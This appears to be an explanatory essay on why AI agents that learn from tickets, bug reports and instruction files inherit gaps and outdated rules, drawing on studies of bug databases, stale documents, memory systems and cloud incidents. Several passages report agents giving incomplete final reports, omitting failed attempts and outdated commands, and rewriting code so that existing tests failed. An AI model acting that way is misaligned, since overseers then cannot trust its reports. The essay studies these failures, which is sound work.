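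A good log of past calls isn't enough if the agent can't learn about new ones. It may know that the manager's approval settles the matter, but if the manager keeps phoning Marta, the agent will still have to guess whether the request in front of it has been approved. The shop would have to get the manager to put approvals on the ticket.

### Asking someone, or handing the case over

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk by Caruana, recounts that the pneumonia researchers asked the doctors about the asthma rule at the next project meeting. After some thought, the doctors said that most of the asthma patients had probably been admitted immediately. They were describing what usually happens, and the "probably" suggests that they had not checked individual files. But their answer was enough to show that nobody should act on the rule.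 The researchers knew to ask only because one of their less accurate models had produced the rule as readable text.

An agent could find questions to ask by comparing similar tickets that ended differently. If the desk paid 37% of late requests and refused the rest, and nothing on the tickets explains the difference, someone should ask the staff how they chose. Judging by the AI builders in Shi and colleagues' tests, an agent would probably need to be told to look for this kind of split. Asking within days is better, because by spring a colleague may not remember why she paid a request in November.

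If nobody can explain the split, the agent can pass such requests to a person. At three minutes each, 1,000 late requests would take 50 hours. That may be worthwhile to avoid refusing 300 customers whose refunds the manager had approved, especially if late requests are a small part of the desk's work. The person has to be someone who gets the manager's calls, because anyone else would also have to guess which refunds were approved.

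An agent that abstains only where past decisions were split will miss cases like asthma. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually got the same treatment and mostly survived, so a model could confidently rate their risk as low. The same problem arises with screen recordings in which every check succeeds.

Finding such mistakes requires testing the decisions themselves. Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical to send randomly chosen patients home, since some would have been better off in hospital. They suggested a trial that would give randomly chosen doctors access to a model's predictions and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The refund desk can experiment more freely. It could let the agent decide a random sample of late requests below $15 and have the manager review the results, including the refusals.

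## Bug reports and clinic files: what goes unwritten

Staff at the refund desk write up some kinds of request more often than others, so their notes could mislead as a whole even if each one were complete and accurate. This is selection bias, which arises when recorded work differs systematically from the work people do.

Suppose the desk handles 1,000 requests in a month, of which 900 are routine and 100 turn into disputes. Every request leaves a ticket, but staff add a note explaining what happened for only 45 of the routine requests (5%), compared with 80 of the disputes (80%). Disputes are then 10% of the requests but 64% of the notes (80 out of 125).

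An agent that learned from the notes would overestimate how suspicious the staff are. Suppose staff ask for extra proof in 90% of disputes and 10% of routine requests. If disputes make up 10% of all requests but 64% of those in the notes, staff ask for extra proof in 18% of all requests and 61% of the recorded ones.

An agent that can tell a dispute from a routine request can avoid this mistake by learning how staff treat each. It can still go wrong if the decision affects whether anyone writes a note. Suppose staff refuse 40 of 100 disputed refunds and pay the other 60, but write up every refusal and only 40 of the payments. Half of the notes on disputed refunds will then record refusals, although staff refused only 40% of the requests.

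### Ten bugs at Microsoft

To find out how much a company's records leave out, someone has to reconstruct the same events another way. Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, did this for ten software bugs from three product divisions at Microsoft. Each bug had a database entry, much like a ticket. They chose nine at random from bugs closed in the previous two weeks and got the tenth from customer support, to include one that had come through the company's escalation channels.

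They reconstructed each bug's history in four stages. A program could produce the first version from the bug's database entry, and the second by adding emails and other databases. For the third, a person read all of this material and worked out how it fitted together. For the fourth, they interviewed the people involved, 26 in all.

Across the ten bugs, the total number of events found was 103 after the first stage, 315 after the second, 519 after the third and 617 after the last, which added interviews. A careful reader could therefore find most of the events without talking to anyone. Of the 98 events that interviews added, 93 belonged to two bugs, and four bugs gained none.

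The written material was worse than the count indicates. The database entries were incomplete for all ten bugs and wrong or misleading for seven. Even with every email and document Aranda and Venolia could find, the histories of nine bugs lacked important details.

Some errors were in basic fields. One entry attributed a fault in a test to the program. Another gave the outcome as "won't fix" instead of "by design", which means that the program was working as intended. Some listed owners had done nothing about the bug, while people who had worked on it were not listed. Two entries stayed open long after the bugs were fixed because someone had forgotten to close them.

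Aranda and Venolia then sent a survey to 1,500 Microsoft developers, testers and program managers about the last bug each had helped to resolve. According to the 110 who replied, 26% of entries had missing, incomplete or wrong information about the cause of the bug, and 35% had the same problem with the action taken to fix it. The listed owner had led the work on only 34% of bugs and had nothing to do with 11%. Only 7% of those invited replied, so the survey may have some selection bias of its own.

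Interviews were most useful for explaining why people had done things. One developer added hundreds of lines of code shortly after somebody found a bug. He had copied them from his old company's code, which Microsoft had acquired when it bought the company. Someone who saw only the commit might have taken him for an extremely fast programmer. Another time, a tester filed a bug although she suspected it was a false alarm.

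Ten bugs at one company can't show how common each problem is elsewhere. Aranda and Venolia doubted that Microsoft was unusually careless, but thought that open-source projects, which do most of their talking in writing, might have fuller records. A later study of several projects partly supports the Microsoft findings. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013), It Will Never Work in Theory's review of that study, reports that many of the thousands of bug reports examined were misclassified. The review describes the study as, in one sense, a large-scale replication of the Microsoft work, but checking classifications can't reveal unrecorded conversations.

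### Good reasons for bad files

People often have sensible reasons for leaving a file incomplete. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel discussed this in "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967). He and his colleagues wanted to use a psychiatric outpatient clinic's files to learn how it chose which applicants to treat, but the files lacked much of the information they needed.

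One reason was that the staff would have had to spend time collecting facts that a researcher might want years later, or never. Routine work is especially likely to go unrecorded, since a note about an ordinary refund takes a minute to write and probably nobody will read it. One of the Microsoft teams held daily meetings in which most bugs got a minute of discussion or less. The team decided not to fix one of the ten bugs, and Aranda and Venolia had to ask why.

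Garfinkel also thought that researchers misunderstood what the files were for. The researchers wanted what he called an actuarial record, from which a stranger could count cases and calculate rates. The staff were keeping something closer to a record of a contract, so that they could show, if anyone asked, that the clinic had dealt with a patient properly. They could keep entries short and vague because they expected their readers to be colleagues who knew how the clinic worked. A researcher without that knowledge might misread an entry, and one who used that knowledge would be assuming part of what she was trying to find out.

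A file written to justify a decision is therefore poor evidence of how people reached that decision. If the refund desk's staff write their notes for the shop's auditors, an agent trained on the notes will mostly learn which explanations auditors accept. Ginsberg, a psychology professor who cites Garfinkel's chapter, attributes distortions in psychiatric records to short-sighted adaptations to the care environment. Ginsberg wants insurers and accrediting bodies to anticipate how their demands for data affect what clinicians write.

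Staff may keep a second set of notes for themselves. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* distinguishes nurses' administrative records from their clinical ones. Nurses find the clinical documents more useful in their work, but most of those documents don't end up in the patient's medical record, while most of the administrative ones do. An agent with access to every medical record in the hospital could still lack the notes that nurses rely on most.

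People tend to talk about sensitive matters rather than write them down. In two of the Microsoft cases, groups argued over which of them was responsible for a bug. This affected how the work went, but Aranda and Venolia say they could not have learned about such disputes without interviews. At the refund desk, a colleague who thinks a customer is lying will probably tell Marta across the table rather than write it in the file, because the customer might one day read it. If conversations at the table were recorded, colleagues might just have them in the corridor instead.

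Failures often go unexplained too, because once the software works again, few people need to know what was wrong. Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010), in *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, read the entries for 50 bugs that IBM developers had marked as fixed without linking them to any change in the code. They could not work out what had happened in 14% of these cases, because no comment gave the bug's final status.

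### Serious bugs with missing links

Even if you know these reasons, it's hard to guess which cases a record will over-represent. Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009), in *Fair and Balanced?*, studied bug fixes in open-source projects including Eclipse, a tool for programmers, and the Apache web server. Developers were supposed to link each bug to its fix by putting the bug's number in the message of the commit that fixed it. Researchers use these links to find out which parts of a program tend to contain bugs, but only 8% to 55% of the fixed bugs in these projects were linked.

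In most of the projects where Bird and colleagues could check, developers linked serious bugs less often than minor ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought developers would take more care over serious bugs. At Apache, developers had linked 63% of the minor bugs they fixed but only 15% of the "blockers", the most serious kind. People fixing blockers may have been in too much of a hurry, but the study doesn't establish the reason.

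Experienced developers were over-represented as well. In one Eclipse dataset, developers with at least 188 earlier fixes closed half of all fixed bugs, while those with at least 457 closed half of the linked bugs. A researcher who looked only at linked bugs might conclude that experienced developers' work was especially prone to bugs. AspectJ, a smaller project where three people closed 81% of the bugs, showed none of these biases.

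To test whether such biases affect predictions, Bird and colleagues used BugCache, a program that keeps a running list of the places in the code most likely to contain bugs. When trained on all the linked bugs in an Eclipse dataset, it caught about 90% of bugs at every severity level. When trained only on minor bugs, it did better on minor bugs than on critical ones, and the reverse was true when it was trained only on critical bugs. It also did poorly on bugs closed by inexperienced developers when trained only on those closed by experienced ones.

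Bird and colleagues exaggerated the bias in these tests on purpose, because they had no complete set of fixes to compare with. The tests show that a skewed record can skew predictions, but not how much harm the bias in the real records did.

Nguyen and colleagues studied a more complete record from IBM's Jazz project, which required developers to name a bug or task whenever they changed the code. Of its fixed entries, 82% were linked to a code change. Even with this rule, the bias toward experienced developers remained, though the bias toward less serious bugs was absent. About half of the 50 unlinked bugs they read seemed to have disappeared as a side effect of other changes, so there was no obvious change to link to.

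Researchers disagree about how much flawed bug data matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that many entries in the Jazz database were tasks or requests, not bugs, but counting them all as bugs barely changed which parts of the program appeared to have the most bugs. *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (Herraiz, 2012) reports preliminary results in which missing links had a negligible effect under some conditions. Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2022), however, consider inaccurate labels a severe threat to the validity of bug prediction research.

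Whether the gaps in a record matter probably depends on what someone wants from it. A refund desk's notes could correctly show which lamp model breaks most often, as long as staff are equally likely to write up a breakage of any model, but they would still give the wrong share of customers who have to send extra proof.

### Correcting for missing notes

If the desk knows how often staff write up each kind of request, it can correct the totals by reweighting. It divides 1 by the probability that a request gets a note and counts each note that many times. A note on a routine request counts as 20 (1 ÷ 0.05), and a note on a dispute counts as 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8):

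45 × 20 = 900 routine requests

80 × 1.25 = 100 disputes

This recovers the true mix only because the probabilities are right. Bird and colleagues cite research showing that a proper correction requires knowing how the chance of being recorded depends on the case. Someone who assumed that staff wrote up 10% of routine requests, instead of the actual 5%, would estimate 450 of them and conclude that disputes were 18% of the desk's work.

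Reweighting can't help with cases that staff never record. Suppose ten of the 900 routine requests involve wedding presents and nobody writes notes about those. The 45 routine notes are then all about other things, and multiplying them by 20 gives 900 ordinary requests and no wedding presents. The total still comes to 1,000, so you can't tell from it that a kind of request is missing. The correct weight for a wedding present would be 1 divided by 0, and there is no note to apply it to.

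The desk could instead choose requests at random as they arrive and write a full note on each, however dull. A sample of 50 would contain about five disputes and 45 routine requests. It would also have a 60% chance of missing all ten wedding presents. With 300 requests, that chance would fall to about 3%, but at three minutes a note, the writing would take 15 hours. The selection has to be random because Marta would probably pick the interesting cases, which already have notes.

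Interviews can uncover rare habits with less effort. Somebody could choose a few closed tickets each week and ask the colleague who handled each one what happened, including anything that isn't in the ticket. A colleague who remembers one wedding present can explain the rule for all of them. But she can't reliably say how often they come up, and her explanation may be a rationalisation. Interviews that start from tickets also miss requests that never had a ticket. Aranda and Venolia's study had the same limitation, because they chose their bugs from the database and so couldn't find any that people had fixed without making an entry.

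The desk could use interviews to find out what kinds of requests exist, and live samples to estimate how common they are. For requests as rare as those about wedding presents, it could skip the estimate and give the agent the rule.

### Agents that inherit the gaps

Direct tests of how a skewed archive changes an agent's decisions are hard to find, but agent builders report trouble with unwritten knowledge. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents at 12 organisations, who said that much of what an agent needed to know about a project had never been in its code or documents. One said that a person can ask a developer why the code looks the way it does, but "the model has no way to ask."

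Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 builders. About 84% considered turning recurring knowledge into written instructions effective, and about as many favoured having the agent stop and consult a person when it lacked something. These are opinions, mostly from people with a stake in agents working well. Neither practice helps with a gap that the agent doesn't notice.

An agent may well not notice that a document is missing something. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a company's technical documents and reports anything missing from them. A user asked whether a document was out of date, because it didn't mention a newer method that he had found in two others. The agent correctly explained how the three documents fitted together but reported no gap. It recorded one only after the user suggested adding a cross-reference to spare others the same search. Most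 people who get a correct answer probably don't reply with suggestions, so an agent that relies on them will find only some of the gaps.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes another approach, in which a system for training customer-support agents checks human operators' old replies against the company's knowledge base and available data. When a reply relies on a rule that isn't in any document, an editor asks the team responsible and adds the answer to the knowledge base. This can recover unwritten rules that affected what operators told customers. It would miss the refund desk's Friday rule, because operators don't tell customers that the payment system tends to pay twice.

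Coding agents also leave gaps in their records. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what an observer can learn about a programming task from an agent's reports with what they can learn from the full recording of its work. In 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, observers who had only the reports did 34.8 points worse. The agents left out details such as failed attempts and workarounds, much as people do when they close a bug.

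If a company saves only these reports, the next agent will learn from an archive that makes the work look smoother than it was. The company usually has no recording of what Marta said across the table, but it can save the full recording of an agent's work. It could then check a random sample of those recordings for what the reports leave out.

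## Outdated documents: following a practice that has changed

Even a complete archive can mislead an agent, because people may have changed how they work since they created it. A stale convention is a practice that a record shows correctly for its time but that no longer applies. Suppose Marta tells her colleagues over lunch in October that they can now approve refunds of up to $250 without asking her. The September tickets in which somebody asked her about a $220 refund are still accurate, but they are now bad examples to follow.

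### How an accurate ticket goes out of date

Tickets also go out of date when tools or staff change. Once the payment system stops paying twice, the ban on refunds after four on a Friday loses its purpose, though it remains a norm until the six drop it. If Marta retires, the chat log will still contain hundreds of requests for her approval, and an agent that learned from them might send its own requests to an account nobody reads.

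Often nobody records the change. After that lunch, Marta's colleagues stop writing to her about $220 refunds, so the new tickets differ from the old ones only by a missing message. An agent could conclude that somebody forgot to ask her just as easily as that the practice had changed.

Written rules have the same problem, because changing how people work doesn't change the document. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools after first saving them. People who do edit a file may still miss the outdated line. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examines three such lines in the instruction files of active software projects. Developers had edited the files 2, 4 and 13 times after the lines became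 wrong, but left the lines in place every time.

### Ninety old tickets and ten new ones

Suppose the archive contains 100 refunds between $200 and $250. In 90 of them a colleague asked Marta first, and in the ten since October nobody did. Software picks five at random for the agent's input, and the agent does what most of them show. It will follow the new rule only if at least three of the five are new:

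P(at least three new) = [C(10,3) · C(90,2) + C(10,4) · C(90,1) + C(10,5)] / C(100,5) ≈ 0.7%

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k tickets from n. The old rule has a majority in about 99% of draws. In 58% of draws all five tickets are old, so the agent sees no sign of the change.

Picking more tickets makes this worse. If the software picks 21 or more, the old rule is certain to have a majority, because there are only ten new tickets. If the desk handles ten such refunds a week, the new tickets won't catch up with the old ones until nine weeks after the change. If the agent handles these refunds itself, the new tickets may never catch up. It will ask Marta every time, and each of its own tickets will add another recent example of the old rule.

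Real retrieval software usually picks the most similar tickets instead of random ones, but old and new tickets describe similar cases. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) scored pairs of statements on a common similarity measure with a maximum of 1. Contradictory statements averaged 0.81 and restatements of the same fact 0.80. Changing a port number from 8000 to 8080 alters a sentence less than rewording it does, so similarity scores can't be used to tell which statement is current, or even whether two statements disagree.

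### One outdated sentence

An agent that knows the current rule can still go wrong if it reads an old document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals, in which official sources once supported one answer and now support another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. In one of the legal reversals, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

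The researchers first asked each model a question without any document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a sentence of outdated guidance added to the input and labeled as documentation from a given year. They counted only correct answers that became wrong, which excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

On about 50 medical questions each, the outdated sentence overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B, both small models that Ahmed and colleagues ran on their own computers. Nothing in the input told the models to trust the sentence. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the documentation wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. The lower figures are better evidence of a weakness, because the higher ones partly reflect the models following that instruction. But a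 company that wants its agent to follow its documents would probably give a similar instruction.

With the instruction, an outdated sentence overturned 17% to 35% of correct software answers across four models, compared with 66% to 91% in medicine. The study doesn't establish why software answers were more resistant. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

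Given an up-to-date sentence, each of six models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly, but they tended to follow whatever they received, old or new. Asking a model whether a document is outdated may not help. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but when instructed to follow them in a separate test, it still got 35 of 53 questions wrong. It also gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current documents, so its labels were unreliable.

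### Dates and end dates

If every document had a date, a careful reader might be expected to notice which ones were old. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old guidance ended. They gave four models the same question and the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly asked. On the first date the guidance still applied, and on the second it had ended. They then calculated:

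gap = share of old answers while the guidance applied − share of old answers after it ended

A model that always switched at the right time would have a gap of 1. With dates alone, the four models had gaps of 0.04 to 0.14. When the input also included the old guidance's end date, the two large models almost always switched. Qwen2.5 72B had a gap of 1.00, and Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 0.94 with the end date in a sentence and 1.00 with it in a small table. The two small models had gaps of only 0.18 to 0.42.

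This comparison slightly overstates how useful end dates are. A publication date doesn't settle whether guidance still applies, because a ten-year-old rule may be in force and last month's may not be. With an end date, the model only has to compare two dates. The result shows that large models can use an end date when somebody supplies one, but it is weak evidence about whether they could work out for themselves that a rule had ended. The test also used short, artificial questions with two answer choices, and models from 2024.

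The refund desk could add a line to its notes saying that the $200 limit applied until October 6, but somebody would have to remember to do so. Some changes also have no exact date, such as when the six gradually stop asking for photographs of breakages.

An incomplete record of which documents have been replaced can be worse than no record. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had models check answers that cited internet standards. In 24 cases, a later standard had replaced the cited one. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of the 24. The researchers then added an official-looking record, edited to remove these replacements and list the old standards as in force. With this record, Gemini caught one and GPT-5.5 caught nine.

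A warning that the record might omit replacements brought the numbers back up to 22 and 23. But the models also started raising false alarms again about old standards that later standards had only amended. If somebody adds end dates to most of the refund desk's old rules but misses one, an agent may trust that rule more than it would have if none of the rules had dates.

### When the newest record is an exception

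A simpler remedy is to prefer recent records, which requires only the dates already on tickets. Ahmed and colleagues tried a program that scored each document half on how well it matched the question and half on its year, with a small bonus for wording that indicated a replacement. With correct dates, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Even in the best case, Qwen2.5 7B's share of overturned legal answers was still 54%, down from 64%. The program helped little when the documents had no dates, and it never chose the current document when the dates were wrong.

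Sorting records by date can also push out the relevant one. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, turned 130 real software changes into pairs of short statements, one with the old value and one with the new. A small model then used retrieved statements to answer questions about the current values. It answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, but only 50.8% when the newest of the retrieved statements were put first. With this ordering, the model tried to answer only 72 of the 130 questions, probably because recent statements about other subjects had displaced the relevant one.

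Even the newest relevant record may be an exception. Suppose the latest ticket for a $220 refund involves a customer who has reported three broken lamps in a month, so the colleague asked Marta despite the new limit. An agent that copies the latest ticket would go back to asking Marta about every refund of that size. It could instead follow the majority of the last five tickets. If one refund in ten is an exception, three or more of the five would be exceptions less than 1% of the time. But after a real change, the agent would need to see three new tickets before it switched, and using more than five tickets would delay the switch further.

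### Memory that retires old facts

Software can also keep track of which fact replaced which. The first of Yadav's two studies, from June 2026, tests MemStrata, a memory system his company develops. MemStrata breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "approval limit, is, $200". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system closes the old entry and opens a new one. It keeps the closed entry, with the times it started and stopped applying, but no longer retrieves it for ordinary questions.

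Yadav tested MemStrata on four sets of 20 to 30 changes, such as new function names and settings. When the model had to give an answer, ordinary retrieval produced the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time, and MemStrata did so 0% to 3% of the time. But he wrote the statements from templates that differed in a single value, and he used their order of arrival instead of real dates. On messier text, the system extracted only about 44% of the changes correctly. The refund desk's rule about "customers of long standing" would be hard to express as a single value.

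His October study found a more serious problem. With the 130 pairs of statements, the system's accuracy was 98.5%. Yadav then added every old statement a second time, as might happen if an agent opened an old manual. The system treated each one as a new change and restored the old value, and accuracy fell to 10.8%. Adding a guard that blocked any retired value from being restored raised accuracy to 97.7%. He designed the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases, so the 97.7% may be too high.

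The guard has an unavoidable cost, because some changes really are reversed. Consider two ways in which the desk's records could mention the approval limit three times:

- Marta sets the limit at $200 and later at $250, and then the agent reads last year's training notes, which give $200. The limit is still $250.
- Marta sets the limit at $200 and later at $250, and after a month of bad refunds she goes back to $200. The limit is now $200.

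In both cases the sequence is $200, $250, $200. A program that sees only the values and their order must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Yadav presents a formal proof of this. In practice, the program also needs to know whether the last entry came from somebody changing the rule or from somebody reading about it.

The guard would fail every year on seasonal rules. Suppose the memory stores the desk's return deadline as one value, which is normally thirty days but changes in December to the end of January for Christmas presents. When the deadline changed back to thirty days, the guard would reject that as a retired value, and the agent would go on applying the January deadline.

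A model can answer with an outdated value even when the text makes clear which value is current. In another test on the 130 questions, Yadav gave the model either the current value alone or a sentence saying what the value had been and what it was now. Mentioning the old value reduced accuracy from 0.954 to 0.846 and raised the share of answers that gave the outdated value from 0.8% to 14.6%. The model had 7 billion parameters, about the size of the small models that made poor use of end dates in the other study, so a larger model might do better.

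Yadav's results call for some caution. His own software selected the 130 changes from 707 software fixes as clean replacements of one value. A smaller model from the same family graded the answers, and he has a commercial interest in the system. These limitations don't affect the logical point about reversals.

### Deleting the old tickets

Old records can do a lot of harm, but the desk may still need them because an old rule can still be the right one for some cases. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from thirty days to fourteen for orders placed after October 6. A customer who ordered on October 1 still has thirty days, but an agent with no record of the old rule would refuse her on day 20. Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Knowing the Store*, therefore treat a replaced fact as harmful when someone asks what is true now and as legitimate when someone asks what changed.

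A ticket also usually shows several norms, and only one of them has changed. The ninety tickets about $220 refunds may include the desk's only examples of wedding presents. Deleting those tickets to remove the old approval limit would also delete the evidence for the gift card norm.

Deleting an outdated rule is less risky than leaving it in place, but correcting it is better still. Mehtiyev and colleagues had agents fix bugs in software projects with an outdated instruction left in place, corrected or removed. One instruction named a folder that developers had since moved. Agents went to the old folder in 55 of 80 runs with the outdated instruction, 20 of 80 without it and none with the corrected one. Without the instruction, some agents apparently guessed the old location from how the code was organised. Another instruction gave an outdated command for running tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took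 about six steps per bug with the corrected command and about eight when the command was outdated or missing.

The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three versions, so anyone who looked only at the results would have missed the problem. They used the outdated command or folder in 133 runs and mentioned it in their final reports in only 21 of those. No agent corrected an instruction file, though nobody had asked them to. At the refund desk, an agent might write to Marta's old account, get no reply and ask somebody else, but leave the outdated instruction uncorrected.

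### Checking against what people do now

To test outdated conventions directly, Xu and Wu built 40 small programming projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might require Python's print command for progress messages while the code used Python's logging tool. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

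Claude Code mentioned a conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but it usually followed the file anyway and sometimes described the existing code as wrong. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. A refund agent that behaved the same way might reopen the ten new tickets and ask Marta to approve them.

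Xu and Wu's explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. To test a remedy, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices and reported conflicts in all 160 runs. This fits the explanation, but the sentence might have worked for other reasons.

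Ahmed and colleagues, Yadav, and Shah and colleagues tested facts and published rules. Xu and Wu tested outdated conventions, but these were written down in a file. None of them tested an agent that had worked out an unwritten habit from old records and kept following it after people had stopped, so applying their results to the refund desk's habits is an inference. The problem could be worse there, because a model may know from its training that a medical guideline has changed, but its training included nothing about Marta's limit. It could also be milder, because a ticket is a record of what somebody did, not an instruction to do the same.

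Current evidence clearly helps, which fits RepoNorm's preference for current code over old commits. In a test with 40 invented code changes, Yadav found that a model answered none of the questions correctly from an outdated summary and 97.5% correctly from the current code.

But current behaviour can be the outdated part. If programmers agreed on Monday to switch from print to logging, on Tuesday the instruction file is right and nearly all the code is old. An agent with Xu and Wu's extra sentence would follow the code, but it would also report the conflict, which would at least give somebody a chance to correct the agent. Xu and Wu didn't test this case, since the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects.

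At the refund desk, an agent has no equivalent of current code to check. It could look at how the six handled refunds over the last few weeks, but it couldn't tell a new norm from carelessness. For a rule like the approval limit, the agent would do better to show Marta the ten tickets in which nobody asked for her approval and ask whether she minds. If the limit has changed, she could write down the new one, when it began and who decided it, so that a later reader can tell a real reversal from an old training note.

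## Cloud incidents: looking up past cases or training on them

When Marta changes her limit, removing the old tickets helps an agent that looks them up, but not one whose model was trained on them. Researchers at Microsoft have tried both retrieval and fine-tuning on records of failures in cloud services, the remote computers and software that other companies rent.

### A record of something going wrong

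An incident is an outage or other fault that affects users. A customer or a monitoring program reports it, and the engineer on call looks for the cause. The finished record usually has a title, a summary, the root cause and the steps that ended the problem.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, give the example of a customer who could not connect a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to a Microsoft product. The attempt kept timing out. The root cause was that the machine was private and the customer's workspace was public, and Microsoft didn't support connecting the two directly. (This is Toufique Ahmed, not the Ahmed who tested outdated documents.)

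The model has to write the root cause from only the title and summary as they stood when the incident began. Past incidents can help because faults recur. Hardware breaks in familiar ways, and a fix may take months to reach every customer.

### Training on 35,820 past causes

Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3 and one of GPT-3.5 on 35,820 incidents, going through them four times. The model received each incident's title and summary, and training raised the probability it gave to each token of the recorded cause, much as behavioral cloning does with recorded clicks.

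The largest models had 175 billion parameters, and changing them all would have been expensive. The researchers therefore used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each of the model's large tables of numbers, W, as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only B, a tall, narrow table, and A, a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many.

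The researchers then compared the models' answers with the recorded causes of 2,621 later incidents. One measure was BLEU-4, which counts the runs of up to four words that two texts share and has a maximum of 100. Fine-tuning raised the GPT-3.5 model's score from 1.35 to 4.24. RoBERTa, an older and far smaller model, scored almost the same after training, 4.21, even though it gave only 160 different answers across all the incidents. A vague sentence like "There is a bug in the code" overlaps a little with many recorded causes.

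Ahmed and colleagues interviewed 25 engineers who had handled recent incidents and asked them to rate suggested causes from 1 to 5 for correctness. RoBERTa averaged 1.56, the GPT-3.5 model 2.56 and the largest GPT-3 model 2.88. The engineers picked the best of five suggestions from each GPT model, whereas RoBERTa made only one. One engineer was impressed that a model had found a cause his team discovered only in its review after the incident. Others worried about rare incidents and about losing time to a wrong suggestion.

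### Twenty similar incidents in the input

A year later, Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4*, tried retrieval. They call the company whose records they used "CompanyX", but all seven worked at Microsoft, and four had taken part in the earlier study. Their system had 98,308 past incidents to search, and it worked as follows:

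1. GPT-3.5 shortens each old record. In one example, a summary shrinks from 864 tokens to 89.
2. A second model, the encoder, turns each shortened record into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. Its developers trained it to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers.
3. When a new incident arrives, the encoder turns its title and summary into a vector too, and a program finds the old vectors nearest to it.
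4. The program puts the 20 nearest incidents, with their causes, into GPT-4's input, followed by the new incident and the words "Root Cause:". GPT-4 continues from there.

"Nearest" has its ordinary geometric meaning. The distance between vectors q and x is

d(q, x) = √Σ(qᵢ − xᵢ)²

If each vector had only two numbers, a new incident at (0.9, 0.1) would be 0.14 from an old incident at (0.8, 0.2) and 1.13 from another at (0.1, 0.9), so the program would choose the first old incident.

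GPT-4 with retrieval scored 24.8% higher than a fine-tuned GPT-3, on average, across six measures of how similar the suggested cause was to the recorded one. Engineers also rated the suggested causes for 28 of their own incidents. Correctness ratings were low for both methods, averaging 2.47 with retrieval and 1.72 with fine-tuning on a five-point scale.

### Why this didn't settle the question

The two systems used different models, so some of the difference may be because GPT-4 was better than GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-4, but they did use retrieval with weaker models. With retrieval, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 6% lower on average than the fine-tuned GPT-3. Another GPT-3.5 model scored about 15% higher, yet engineers rated it 1.69, slightly below the fine-tuned model.

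The systems also had different amounts of data, since the fine-tuned GPT-3 learned from only the latest 20,000 incidents. Because of a technical limit, it learned to predict only the causes. Two other models, which learned to predict the incident descriptions as well, did about 5% better than GPT-3.

Retrieving past incidents clearly helped GPT-4. With none in its input, it scored 19% below the fine-tuned GPT-3. But when the researchers gave a version of GPT-4 as many incidents as would fit in its input, about 160, its scores fell by 10%.

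All of these models are now obsolete. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 on public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. Giving the models five similar past incidents brought modest and uneven gains, perhaps partly because the collection holds only 950 reports, which makes close matches scarcer. The researchers didn't fine-tune any model for comparison.

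### Tests on the same records

The cleanest comparison comes from code review. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When More Retrieval Hurts*, used the same models and the same two collections of past reviews, each with more than 100,000 examples, for both methods. Two experienced programmers then judged reviews that Llama 3.1 had written for 200 pieces of code:

| Method | Useful reviews out of 200 |
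|---|---|
| Neither | 27 |
| Retrieval | 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 115 |
| Both | 132 |

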